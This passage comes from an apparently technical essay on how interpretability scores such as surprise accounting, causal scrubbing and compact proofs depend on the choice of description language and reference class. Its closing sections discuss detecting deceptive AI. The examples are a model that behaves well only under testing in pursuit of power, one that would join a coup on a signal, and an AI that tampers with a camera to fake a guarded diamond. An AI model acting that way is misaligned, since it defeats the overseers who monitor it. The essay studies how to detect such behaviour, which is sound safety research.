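The estimator's length also makes no difference when two explanations use the same estimator. When the estimators differ, their lengths matter in much the same way as the definition of a new word. Suppose the procedure that tracks everything adds 2,000 bits to the program. With 100 wires, it saves 4,949 bits on the first network, which is already more than it adds (own calculation). The program's length depends on the programming language, so counting it still requires a choice of language.

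Adding bits for running time is the most promising safeguard, because it also penalizes running the network on every input. But the result depends on how many bits each step adds. Running the Boolean circuit on all inputs takes 256 × 15 = 3,840 gate evaluations. At 1 bit per step, this brute-force approach totals 3,841 bits, while the full pattern totals about 46 if checking each of its 23 facts takes one step.

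Some measures in complexity theory instead add the logarithm of the running time. Brute force then has the lower total, at 12.9 bits compared with 27.5 for the full pattern. With 16 inputs its total is still lower, at 22 bits compared with 52.6, even though it takes about 2 million gate evaluations (own calculations). Each added input adds about 1 bit to the logarithm of brute force's running time and 3 bits to the description of the pattern.

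### Counting paths in causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests explanations by experiment. A hypothesis about a network implies that some of its activations don't matter for a behavior. The test replaces those activations with ones from other inputs and checks whether the behavior stays the same. Redwood Research used the method to study how a small language model continues patterns from earlier in a text and how another small model checks whether parentheses balance.

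Causal scrubbing can also serve as an estimator. Someone first draws the network as a graph and gives every path from input to output its own copy of the input. By default, the estimator replaces each copy with a separate random input from the dataset, so no information about the real input reaches the output. The argument specifies which paths keep the real input and which of the others share a replacement. If the dataset has |D| inputs, each path that keeps the real input adds log₂|D| bits of information gain. If all T paths keep it, the explanation takes T × log₂|D| bits.

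But T depends on how the network is drawn. For example, suppose a network has two attention layers of 12 heads each, and every head adds its output to a running total that later heads read. A head reads this total in three ways, to form a query, a key and a value. The query and key determine which positions the head copies from, and the value determines what it copies.

| What counts as a node (own calculations) | Paths | Bits to keep the real input on every path, with 1,024 inputs |
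|---|---|---|
| The whole network | 1 | 10 |
| Each layer | 4 | 40 |
| Each head | 169 | 1,690 |
| Each head, with query, key and value separate | 1,369 | 13,690 |

In every row, the hypothesis is that everything matters, and the estimator runs the original network. The rows differ only in how the network is drawn as a graph. A network with 12 layers of 12 heads has 4,096 paths if each layer is a node and about 23 trillion if each head is a node.

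A coarse drawing can also make a vague hypothesis look as good as a precise one. Suppose only one path matters, from a particular head in the first layer to a particular head in the second. Keeping the real input on this path takes 10 bits in the drawing with a node for each head. In the drawing with a node for each layer, keeping the real input on the path through both layers also takes 10 bits, but that path covers all 144 pairs of heads. Specifying the pairs separately would take 1,440 bits (own calculation). Searching for the drawing with the lowest total would therefore tend toward one that explains nothing, with a single node for the whole network.

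The number of bits also depends on the size of the dataset. With about a million inputs instead of 1,024, each path that keeps the real input adds 20 bits instead of 10, even though the hypothesis is the same. Description length doesn't have this problem, since naming one of 169 paths takes 7.4 bits for any dataset (own calculation).

Methods can differ in running time in ways that these bit counts don't show. Covariance propagation goes through the layers once, while causal scrubbing has to run the network on many inputs with many random replacements. Each of those runs may involve up to T copies of parts of the network.

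### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Jason Gross, in *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that tests like causal scrubbing measure only how faithful an explanation is to the network. The explanation "I ran the model" is perfectly faithful but useless for many purposes. Gross proposes measuring mechanistic detail by the length of a formal proof that the network performs well. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length.

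Gross and colleagues put this into practice with their 151 transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Each has a single attention head, which pays about 3.4 times more attention to a number than to the next smaller one, and then copies what it attends to. Every proof has two parts:

- A general theorem states that, for any network of this kind, a certain computation on the weights returns a number no higher than the true accuracy.
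- A record of running that computation on one particular network gives the guarantee for that network.

They measure a proof's length by the number of floating-point operations in the record, leaving out the theorem. They count the operations by running their code on placeholder arrays that track shapes. They also report how many free parameters a proof leaves unexplained, meaning numbers that must be obtained by going through cases. For brute force, this is 64⁴ inputs times 64 outputs, or 2³⁰.

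| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. A theorem then extends the result to the rest by showing that the network is correct on a sequence if it is correct on all the simpler sequences derived from it. The sub-cubic proofs save more work by grouping the smaller numbers and assuming the worst case within each group.

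This approach scales much better than brute force. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, but the cubic proof takes 2²⁹ and still guarantees 88.4% on average.

Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer parameters unexplained, but they also gave weaker guarantees, so more understanding seemed to go with worse bounds. Within a single type of proof, though, bounds were mostly tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

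### What a different proof system would change

The general theorem plays the same role as the estimator, and the length doesn't include it. The averaging trick shows how much this can matter. A simple method for finding the lowest possible value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) minimizes f and g separately, which allows y to have different values in each. If g depends mainly on y, moving the average of g over z into the first term before minimizing works better. This general fact about sums raises the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2% for roughly the same number of operations. But knowing where to use it came from studying the trained networks, so the theorem contains some uncounted information about them.

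The slides for *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability* give a more extreme example. Part of a proof has to bound how much unexplained noise can change the attention scores within a row. The true maximum is about 1.85. One method bounds it at 5.67 and another at 10.7. Bounding the four matrices behind the noise separately gives 43, and a version of this that needs less computation gives over 2,700. The network and its noise are the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the bounding methods.

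In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a tool of this kind for a harder type of layer. Their networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Earlier explanations treated the ReLU layer as a black box, so checking the layer meant going through every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues noticed that each neuron contributes roughly a thin rectangle under a curve, and that the rectangles together approximate an integral with a known value. This let them bound the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters. Without the formula for the integral, the same facts about the neurons would not have led to a short proof.

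Counting the theorem would affect surprise scores much more than the ranking of proofs. Gross and colleagues leave it out on the grounds that the network's parameters take up much more space than any reasonable theorem. That's less obvious for these networks, which have only 8,320 parameters, or about 33 kilobytes at 32 bits each. A fully formal theorem could well be longer. But a record of 2²¹ operations takes about 8 megabytes at 32 bits per result, so even a 100-kilobyte theorem would add little more than 1% (own calculation). The same theorem would be thousands of times longer than the 23-bit or 40-bit explanations counted in surprise scores.

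Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a proof's length depends on the proof system. They allow any system in which the time to check a proof is proportional to its length, so a proof that takes longer to check must also be longer. Without this rule, the brute-force proof could be a single line that tells the checker to run the network on every input. The rule excludes systems such as Martin-Löf type theory, where a short step can make the checker carry out a long computation, although Gross and colleagues would accept a full record of the checking as the proof.

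If a permitted system needed a hundred steps for each operation, every proof would become a hundred times longer and the ranking would stay the same. The ranking can change if a system needs relatively fewer steps for some operations than for others. Gross and colleagues had to choose how to count the operations for singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simpler parts. They count only the operations needed to check the result, not those needed to find it. This is normal for proofs, but it means a short proof can require a very long search to find.

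In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) use a verifier that takes a network's weights and an explanation and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid for every network and every explanation, including false ones. An explanation therefore can't just state the accuracy, because a verifier that trusted it would sometimes return too high a bound. Proofs have this protection but heuristic explanations don't, because a heuristic estimator is allowed to be wrong.

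### From an explanation to a proof

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any causal explanation of a network. But someone first has to turn the explanation into a verifier, and a poor translation can make a good explanation look bad.

Wu and colleagues compared two explanations of networks that combine reorderings of five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, and so 14,400 possible pairs. In the older explanation, each neuron responds the same way to whole families of reorderings. The newer one also describes how the neurons fit together in a symmetric structure, so a verifier can check an idealized version of the network with a single run and then bound the difference between it and the real network.

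With the newer explanation, the verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 for brute force, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. It guaranteed nothing for about half of the networks, many of which lacked the structure the explanation describes. The older explanation gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. Earlier experiments that altered the networks had seemed to support the older explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results on a network for which it can't be true.

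The 0% is weaker evidence against the older explanation than it looks. Although a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, a loose one may only mean that nobody has found the right verifier. Wu and colleagues wrote the verifiers for both explanations, and they acknowledge that some worst-case assumptions in the verifier for the older one may have been stronger than necessary. They also describe the step from an informal explanation to a rigorous bound as unavoidably informal.

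The threefold gain in speed also depends partly on conventions. Wu and colleagues assume the schoolbook method of multiplying matrices when they compare how the running times grow. Strassen's method would roughly halve the number of multiplications for 120 × 120 matrices but require more additions (own calculation). If only multiplications counted, brute force could make up much of the difference.

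A single recipe for turning explanations into proofs would leave less room for such choices. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines one for crosscoders, which are dictionaries that use one list of features to reconstruct the activity of several layers. To carry an error bound from one layer to the next, the recipe multiplies the bound by the most that the layer can stretch a difference and adds the new error from that layer. Such bounds grow quickly. If each layer can triple a difference and adds an error of 0.01, the bound after eight layers is about 33 (own calculation). For the main test network, a language model with 33 million parameters that writes short stories, the recipe gives meaningful bounds within single layers but not for the whole model.

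The size of the new error depends on the dictionary. The recipe treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature affected it, and counts the effects of the other features as error. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for on average 30% of the total input a neuron receives from features. Training a crosscoder on the same language model with a penalty on the other features raised this to 60%, with almost no loss of accuracy in reconstructing the activations.

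## Two arguments that the dependence is harmless

Surprise scores depend on the assumed frequencies of gates, the distribution of weights, the dictionary of features and the contents of the estimator. Two arguments suggest that this does little harm. The first is that the score is compared with the bits of optimization that went into selecting the network, and both numbers come from the same reference class, so changing the class should affect them together. The second comes from algorithmic information theory. In any two languages that can express every computation, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most a constant.

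### A floor under the score

The Alignment Research Center considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimization used to select it. To count those bits, fix a reference class of networks and let P(B) be the probability that a network drawn at random from it has the behavior B. Finding a network with the behavior by random draws would take about 1/P(B) draws, so obtaining the behavior takes −log₂ P(B) bits of optimization.

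Let E stand for the facts in an explanation. If they guarantee the behavior, every network that satisfies E also has B, so P(E) can't be larger than P(B). It follows that

−log₂ P(E) ≥ −log₂ P(B).

An explanation that guarantees the behavior therefore can't cost less than the behavior's own surprise. The same floor applies to explanations that leave some surprise, provided that the leftover surprise also comes from the reference class. In that case,

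−log₂ P(E) − log₂ P(B given E) = −log₂ P(B) − log₂ P(E given B).

The left side is the total surprise. The right side is the floor plus the surprise of the stated facts once we know the network has the behavior, which can't be negative. The total equals the floor only if every network with the behavior also satisfies the stated facts.

Once the reference class is fixed, rewording an explanation can't get below this floor. But a statement can reach the floor without explaining anything. For example, "The circuit always outputs TRUE" has a surprise of exactly −log₂ P(B), but it only restates the circuit's behavior. Counting bits doesn't exclude such restatements, so ARC also requires the estimate to be mechanistic, meaning that it is derived deductively from the network's structure.

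### One random circuit in twenty

Hilton's Boolean circuit is regular enough that we can calculate the floor exactly. His 23-bit explanation shows that at least one in 2²³ random circuits always outputs TRUE, but some circuits without the full pattern also do.

If the final gate is an AND, the circuit can't always output TRUE, because each half outputs FALSE on some inputs. If it is an OR, the circuit always outputs TRUE exactly when the two wires into it are never both FALSE. Call two such wires a covering pair, and let p be the probability that a wire in the upper half and its counterpart in the lower half cover each other. For the wires that come straight from the inputs, p is 1/2, since exactly one of them must have a NOT. Each layer of gates then combines two pairs of wires into one:

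- If both gates are ORs, it is enough for one of the two incoming pairs to be covering, which has probability 2p − p².
- If one gate is an AND and the other an OR, both incoming pairs must be covering, which has probability p².
- If both gates are ANDs, their outputs can always both be FALSE.

An AND can be paired with an OR in two ways, so the average over the four equally likely cases is (p² + 2p)/4. A NOT after a gate doesn't change the odds, because De Morgan's laws turn it into the other kind of gate with NOTs on its inputs. Over three layers, p falls from 0.5 to 0.3125, then 0.181, then 0.0985. The final gate is an OR half the time, so about 4.9% of random circuits always output TRUE. The surprise of this behavior alone is therefore only 4.3 bits (own calculation).

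The 23-bit explanation is nearly 19 bits above the floor. Among random circuits that always output TRUE, only about one in 413,000 has the full pattern.

Hilton's own circuit also has a shorter explanation, although he expected no further structure to exploit unless some had arisen by fluke. The explanation is shorter because it states less about the gates. Given the final OR gate and the pattern of NOTs, only one of the four possible combinations for a pair of corresponding gates can stop the circuit from always outputting TRUE. That combination is two ANDs if an even number of NOTs lies between each gate and the final gate, and two ORs if the number is odd. Stating that none of the seven pairs has the harmful combination takes 7 × log₂(4/3), or 2.9 bits, while stating that every pair consists of opposite gates takes 7 bits. The total falls from 23 to 18.9 bits, and the circuit still provably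 always outputs TRUE (own calculation).

The 23 bits do match Hilton's recipe for building the circuit. Copying and negating the upper half fixes 23 of the 45 two-way choices, so the recipe applies 23 bits of optimization. Someone who drew random circuits until one always outputted TRUE would need about 20 draws, or 4.3 bits, and would almost never get a circuit with the full pattern. Training is more like this second procedure, since it selects weights for a low loss and not for a particular mechanism. The floor is therefore a safer benchmark for a trained network than a recipe reconstructed afterwards.

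### The default that makes explanations useful

An empty explanation has probability 1, so it adds no bits. If its leftover surprise came from the reference class, its total would be exactly the floor, −log₂ P(B). Oddly, no explanation could then have a lower total than the empty one. For Hilton's circuit, the empty explanation would total 4.3 bits, compared with 23 for the full pattern.

The empty explanation has 256 bits of surprise in ARC's table only because the estimator treats the outputs as independent by default. The outputs are strongly related in the reference class, and the full pattern improves the score only because the default ignores that relationship.

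This default is reasonable for a large trained network, because nobody can add up probabilities over every possible network of that size. But it means the floor holds only for explanations that guarantee the behavior. Suppose that in some other reference class, one circuit in 2²⁰⁰ always outputs TRUE, while all the rest output FALSE on exactly 64 of the 256 inputs. Always outputting TRUE then has a surprise of 200 bits. An estimator that uses only the fact that outputs are TRUE three quarters of the time, and treats them as independent, gives a total of 106 bits (own calculation), which is well below the floor even though it provides no understanding of the circuit.

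### What happens when the reference class changes

Changing the reference class moves both the score and the floor, but not always by the same amount. For example, the full pattern takes 4 bits in the language with a ready-made statement that one half of the circuit is the De Morgan dual of the other. In the matching reference class, a quarter of circuits have dual halves and the rest follow the original odds. About 9.9% of all circuits in this class always output TRUE, so the floor is 3.3 bits (own calculation).

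| Reference class (own calculations, in bits) | Full pattern | Behavior's own surprise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 4.3 | 18.7 |
| A quarter of circuits have dual halves | 4 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

The explanation and the circuit are the same in both rows. Someone using the second reference class would conclude that the full pattern is nearly as good as an explanation can be, while someone using the first would keep looking for a shorter one.

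The comparison works better for the 10-parameter network, whose explanation ARC scored at around 40 bits. ARC judged that this plausibly matches the bits of optimization, because training probably had to make two pairs of coefficients almost equal. We can test this by asking which networks of the same design are equally accurate. In the standard form, with input weights of +1 and −1, the analysis of cases gives these conditions:

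- The input weights have opposite signs, which takes 1 bit.
- Each neuron affects the difference between the two outputs in the correct direction, which takes 2 bits.
- The weight from each neuron to the other is above 1, which takes 4 bits for the two weights.
- The weight from each neuron to itself is above −1, which takes 0.8 bits for the two weights.
- Both near-equalities hold, which takes 22 bits.

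With ARC's even odds for signs and sizes, the floor is about 30 bits (own calculation), and ARC's explanation is 10 bits above it. About 7 of those 10 bits come from repeats and symmetries. The other 3 come from stating that the weight from each neuron to itself is negative, although positive weights would also work.

ARC's judgment therefore holds up fairly well. If the coefficient ratios followed a log-uniform distribution, the two near-equalities would take 5.6 more bits, but this would raise the score and the floor equally, so the gap would stay at 10 bits. The gap is stable because any accurate network of this design must have the near-equalities. In the Boolean circuit, by contrast, most of the full pattern is optional.

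This test was possible because we could list every way for such a small network to succeed. The available estimates for language models cover less. Scherlis and Belrose measure a star-shaped region around one set of trained weights. It contains only the settings that can be reached from those weights in a straight line along which every network behaves similarly. The region leaves out copies with renumbered neurons and all networks that produce the same behavior through a different mechanism, so the true floor could be far below their figure. The floor also depends on how the behavior is defined, because a region of similar predictions is usually smaller than a region of similarly low loss.

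If the yardstick is too high, a network counts as understood too easily. For Pythia 31M, the estimated yardstick is larger than the number of bits in a plain copy of the weights. If that copy were accepted as an explanation, it would score below the yardstick, and the network would count as a full explanation of itself.

### The invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. This length depends on the programming language or, formally, on the choice of universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can simulate any other. The invariance theorem limits that dependence. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) credits the theorem to Kolmogorov, Chaitin and Solomonoff, who found it independently in the 1960s.

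Let U and V be universal machines, and let K_U(s) and K_V(s) be the lengths of their shortest programs for a string s. Since U can simulate V, there is a translator, a program t that makes U run any V-program placed after it. Putting t in front of V's shortest program for s gives a U-program for s. Therefore

K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + length of t.

The translator is the same for every s, so its length is a constant. A translator in the other direction gives the reverse bound.

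Suppose the leftover surprise doesn't depend on how an explanation is written. Switching from language V to language U can then lengthen the leading explanation by at most the length of one translator, and shorten its rival by at most the length of the other. If the leading explanation's total surprise is lower by more than the two lengths combined, the order stays the same. An explanation that leaves less surprise per case gains on its rival with every case, so given enough cases it wins in every universal language.

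The constant is too large to ignore when explanations are short. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He thought this was close enough to make the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* practically unique. But a difference of hundreds of bits is larger than an entire explanation of 23 or 40 bits.

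If each translator takes 200 bits, the theorem guarantees that a ranking survives a change of language only when the lead is more than 400 bits. The full pattern leads the final OR gate by 84 bits. The lead grows by 0.415 bits per case, so it would pass 400 bits after about 1,020 cases, but the circuit has only 256 (own calculation). The theorem also can't be used to rank the 23-bit explanation against the 18.9-bit one. Both leave no surprise, so more cases would not widen the 4-bit difference.

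The order of the choices also matters. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that if we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer sequences, the complexities per symbol converge. But if we fix the sequence and then choose the machines, the difference can be "literally anything". A researcher explaining a particular network is in the second position, because the network is already fixed when they choose the language.

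### Mixing languages

Hedging can take fewer bits when only a few languages are in dispute. An explanation can start by stating which of the K languages it uses, which takes log₂ K bits, rounded up if the message must use a whole number of bits. Sterkenburg proves the corresponding result for predictors. A weighted mixture loses at most −log₂ w bits to any predictor with weight w in it, whatever the data.

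Mixing the six languages used to rescore the Boolean circuit adds at most 2.6 bits. The full pattern then takes about 6.6 bits, because one of the six languages has the word for dual halves (own calculation). Researchers who can't agree on whether to specify addresses separately or jointly could therefore include both languages and add one bit.

A mixture of languages deals well with wasteful codes, since it uses the shorter one. It is less useful when people disagree about what networks are like. The mixture stays close to whichever language makes an explanation shortest, so anyone who adds a language containing their favorite word gets nearly the full benefit of that word. The list of languages therefore has to be fixed before anyone looks at the network, and even then its length matters. A list with a tailor-made language for each of a million possible explanations adds about 20 bits to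 every explanation, which is the same as numbering the explanations from the start.

### Parity and restricted languages

The invariance theorem applies only to languages that can express a translator. Languages that use flags for pairs of wires, numbered lists of features or fixed sets of gates can't express one, and the difference in description length between such languages can grow without limit.

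The standard example is parity, which is TRUE if an odd number of the n inputs are TRUE. An XOR gate computes parity for two inputs, so a chain of n − 1 XOR gates computes it for n. If a circuit can use only AND, OR and NOT gates, and each gate's output can go to only one place, as within each half of Hilton's circuit, it is called a formula. Its size is the total number of times its inputs appear in it.

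Khrapchenko's theorem, which *The quantum adversary method and classical formula size lower bounds* describes, gives a lower bound on this size. Let A be a set of inputs on which the function is FALSE, B a set on which it is TRUE, and C the set of pairs, one from each, that differ in a single position. The size is at least

|C|² / (|A| × |B|).

For parity, take all the inputs of each kind, so that A and B each have 2^(n−1) members. Changing any one of the n positions changes the parity, so every member of A is in n pairs, and C has n × 2^(n−1) members. The bound is therefore n².

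A simple construction reaches this bound when n is a power of 2. It replaces "a XOR b" with "(a and not b) or (b and not a)", which uses each half of the inputs twice. Doubling the number of inputs therefore quadruples the size.

The gap depends on the restriction. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) studies circuits that can reuse the output of a gate. The smallest such circuit for the parity of n inputs has only 3(n − 1) gates, not counting NOTs. *Separating Circuits* (2021) covers the other extreme, formulas that consist of a single OR of many ANDs, and shows that they need at least 2^(n−1) ANDs for parity, each with all n inputs.

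| Language (own calculations, in two-input gates, not counting NOTs) | 8 inputs | 1,024 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| XOR gates | 7 | 1,023 |
| AND, OR and NOT, with reuse | 21 | 3,069 |
| AND, OR and NOT, without reuse | 63 | 1,048,575 |
| One OR of many ANDs | 1,023 | about 10³¹¹ |

In the last language, the score can make a simple mechanism look like memorization. For 8 inputs, listing the 128 ANDs takes 1,024 bits, at 1 bit for each possible NOT. Listing the 256 outputs takes 256 bits, so a lookup table would score better than the listed rule (own calculation). Adding a few layers doesn't remove the problem. *Separating Circuits* proves a bound of Håstad's which implies that a three-layer circuit needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ gates to compute the parity of a million inputs, even if each gate can take any number of wires (own calculation from the bound).

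A universal language avoids these gaps because it can define XOR once and reuse the definition, which plays the role of the translator. A language of covariance flags can't define new terms, and it can't express some facts at any length. For example, if x and y are independent coin flips, then any two of x, y and "x XOR y" determine the third, but flags for pairs of wires can't record this because each pair is independent.

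The theorem therefore supports using an explanation language that allows definitions and counts the bits needed to state them. In such a language, many of the disputed choices of basic vocabulary change the length of an explanation by at most a fixed number of bits. That number may still be too large to ignore when the circuit is small.

### The search for a natural machine

The constant would matter less if one universal machine were the right one. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tries to find that machine. He starts with a natural machine and a string of a million random bits, which has no short program on that machine. He then defines a bad machine that outputs the string when its input is 0. If the input starts with 1, the bad machine runs the rest of the input on the natural machine. The bad machine is also universal, but it gives the random string a one-bit program and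 makes the shortest program for every other string only one bit longer.

Müller noticed that the bad machine needs only 1 extra bit to simulate the natural one, while the natural machine needs about a million to simulate the bad one. He therefore imagined a random walk in which each machine reads random bits and turns into whichever machine those bits make it simulate. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, machines that are hard to simulate would be rare, and the frequencies would give a neutral weighting of all machines.

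The walk doesn't settle into stable frequencies when it covers all universal machines. Müller constructed an endless series of these machines, each of which almost always turns into the next, so the walk can keep moving to new machines forever. Restricting it to a suitable subset can produce stable frequencies, but then someone has to choose the subset, and relabeling all the outputs by a computable rule turns any such subset into another that works equally well. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants will face this ambiguity and must fail.

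*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) offers more hope. It argues that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding for other machines, and that a natural encoding is easier to defend than a natural machine. This is compatible with Müller's result if the defense uses knowledge of what is being described. His relabeling argument shows that the machines' relations to one another don't single out a best one. That leaves open whether some labels are better for describing neural networks, whose weights and connections researchers know something about in advance.

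Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that it isn't enough to accept only machines that are a short translator away from some reference machine. They study AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions using a prior that gives higher probability to environments with shorter programs. For any computable way of acting, they construct a universal machine on which AIXI expects never to receive reward again if it deviates. AIXI then follows that behavior for as long as it expects an average reward above a small threshold, so it never learns that deviating would not have ended its reward.

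With a threshold of one thousandth, this machine can simulate the reference machine with only 10 extra bits (own calculation from their formula). The translator in the other direction is also short if the prescribed behavior is simple, such as doing nothing. Requiring short translators would therefore admit some very bad machines, and as Leike and Hutter note, one would still have to choose the reference machine.

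An ordinary predictor is safer than AIXI, because it keeps receiving data whatever it believes. A search for explanations is more like AIXI, because a greedy search that gets stuck at the final OR gate never reaches the evidence that its language was poor.

Long-run agreement also doesn't make the dependence harmless for methods that people can use. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers predictors that favor sequences with short programs. After a long run of zeros, the simpler continuation is another zero on a natural machine, but it may be a one on what he calls a "gruesome" machine. Defenders reply that all these predictors almost surely converge as data accumulate. But no computer can calculate the predictors exactly, and defenders answer that objection by pointing to computable approximations.

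Neth shows that the two replies conflict. For any computable predictor, someone can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable, yet the predictor never learns to predict it. Different computable predictors fail on different sequences, so two of them may disagree forever. Surprise accounting has the same problem if it measures an explanation by the length of its shortest program. Nobody can compute that length in general, and stopping the search after a fixed time adds another arbitrary choice besides the language.

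Sterkenburg argues that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to the universal ideal for some choice of machine, so advice to approximate the ideal does not rule any of them out. An argument for a particular machine is an argument for particular assumptions about the data. He recommends examining those assumptions directly and asking where they are appropriate.

### The language as a subjective prior

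The best defense of language dependence accepts this conclusion. A description language is equivalent to a set of prior probabilities, and subjective Bayesians hold that a prior expresses what a person believes before seeing the evidence. Solomonoff's *Algorithmic Probability* discusses subjectivity as a property of his method, along with its completeness. Neth thinks that his dilemma creates no new problem for subjective Bayesians. He quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who was not troubled that honest people who communicate freely may still disagree.

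On this view, Hilton's 23 bits validly measure how surprising the full pattern is to someone who expects ANDs to be as common as ORs, and NOTs to be present as often as they are absent. Someone with other expectations can recalculate the score. Surprise depends on expectations, so a score without a prior would be hard to interpret.

The defense is convincing for a researcher who fixes a language, states it and compares several explanations within it. It is much less convincing for a threshold such as full understanding, which other people are supposed to rely on. Two researchers could agree on every fact about Hilton's circuit and still disagree about whether anything remains to explain, because one finds a gap of 18.7 bits and the other finds 0.7 bits.

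Priors about circuits and networks can at least be tested against evidence. If a researcher assumes that a quarter of circuits have dual halves, others can count how many do in a sample from the same source. Finding none in 20 circuits would be expected if the true rate were one in 2²¹, but would have only a 0.3% chance if it were one in four (own calculation).

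## Which facts the language lets an explanation take for granted

Every explanation states some facts without explaining them. Under surprise accounting, a fact is a good candidate for this if it takes few bits to state and removes a lot of surprise. The number of bits depends on the description language, so the choice of language affects which facts go unexplained. This is a serious problem for detecting deception, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test can have the same test results as a model that behaves well all the time.

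Explaining a fact saves fewer bits when the language can already state that fact briefly. Suppose a model has behaved well in 1,000 tests. One explanation is that it behaves well when asked. Another is that it wants power and expects good behavior in tests to help it get power. Both leave no surprise about the tests, so the one that takes fewer bits is preferred. Say the motive takes 60 bits to describe, and deriving each kind of behavior from it takes another 3. If stating a kind of behavior outright takes 20 bits, the motive gives a lower total once it accounts for four kinds. If the language has short words for good behavior, so that each statement takes only 5 bits, the motive has to account for more than 30 kinds. At 3 bits or fewer per statement, the motive never gives a lower total (own calculation).

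### "Obama" after "Barack"

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, centered a 2025 critique on this problem. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plans. As Matolcsi describes it, ARC hopes to train an explanation alongside a model by minimizing some measure of the explanation's quality. The explanation would be far too large for people to read, but other programs could use it to detect deception.

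The main example is that GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". A full account of why these words go together would include the 2008 election, the conditions that led to it and eventually the Big Bang, but none of that history is inside the network. For an explanation of the network, it is a brute fact about the training data that "Obama" usually follows "Barack".

"The model behaves nicely when a prompt asks it to" also describes an observed regularity, but an explanation that stops there doesn't help catch a model that is only pretending. Matolcsi argues that ARC needs a language in which the fact about "Obama" works almost like an axiom, while the claim about nice behavior breaks down easily into claims about the model's motives. He knew of no plan for building such a language and doubted that one was possible.

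Counting bits doesn't distinguish the two cases. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, specifying that one particular token follows another takes about 31 bits. This removes up to 15.6 bits of surprise each time the pair occurs, so the statement can lower the total from the third occurrence on (own calculation). Adding the history of the 2008 election would lengthen the explanation without removing any more surprise. Unfortunately, so would adding motives to the statement that the model behaves nicely.

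### Gravity and the limits of the model's knowledge

Matolcsi's next case shows why it is difficult to require an explanation to go as deep as the model's knowledge and no deeper. In this case, a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, and uses both facts, but has never learned a theory that connects them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately. If each fact takes 30 bits to state separately, while the theory takes 50 bits and each derivation another 3, the explanation using gravity is shorter, at 56 bits compared with 60 (own calculation).

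Searching for the best score would then mean trying to rediscover Newton's physics, which the model never learned. Matolcsi thinks this would be catastrophic for ARC's plan, because the search could use far more compute than training did and run out of compute before it reached anything relevant to deception. The score would not reveal this problem, since it counts the bits in the finished explanation and not the compute used to find it.

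Excluding facts about the outside world wouldn't solve the problem. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can cleanly separate a model's picture of the world from the rest of its thinking, and some facts about that picture matter for safety. If a model would join a coup on seeing a certain signal, people need to know what probability it assigns to seeing that signal. Like human psychology, a model's thinking may also have many quirks whose causes lie outside the model's knowledge.

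He therefore expects that the measure of quality would have to refer to what the AI itself understands, but he worries that this idea treats the AI too much like a person. The idea makes little sense for the small networks that ARC studies, which only pick out the second-largest number in a list.

### A diamond on camera

People often explain events by citing someone's goals. Matolcsi expects to find food in a store because the employees are fairly competent and stacking the shelves is their job. He doesn't need to know where they buy the food or how they transport it. In a world full of agents, there is no other concise way to explain most events, so an explanation of an AI's effects on the world will probably need some steps that cite agents' goals.

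But such steps can hide what people want to know. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners check on the diamond through a camera. The statement "A competent system wants the camera to show a diamond" accounts for the picture whether the AI is guarding the diamond or has tampered with the camera. If this statement takes 20 bits and a description of how the AI guards the vault takes 10,000, the statement scores far better, because both only have to account for the picture. Matolcsi never found out which of these steps ARC would allow.

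ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* had already set a stricter requirement. If a model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera, the explanation must be specific enough to show whether the model is predicting a real person or a faked picture. In the simplest case, it might identify a neuron that encodes the prediction that someone is standing there. Total surprise doesn't impose this requirement, so either the language must make statements about goals long or impossible, or ARC must add a separate rule.

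Christiano seems to favor a language without goals. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he told a reader that the word "trying" would never appear in the system's output. People would instead ask for the probability that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated. This probability should rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, because the explanation includes the mechanisms through which trying has its effects.

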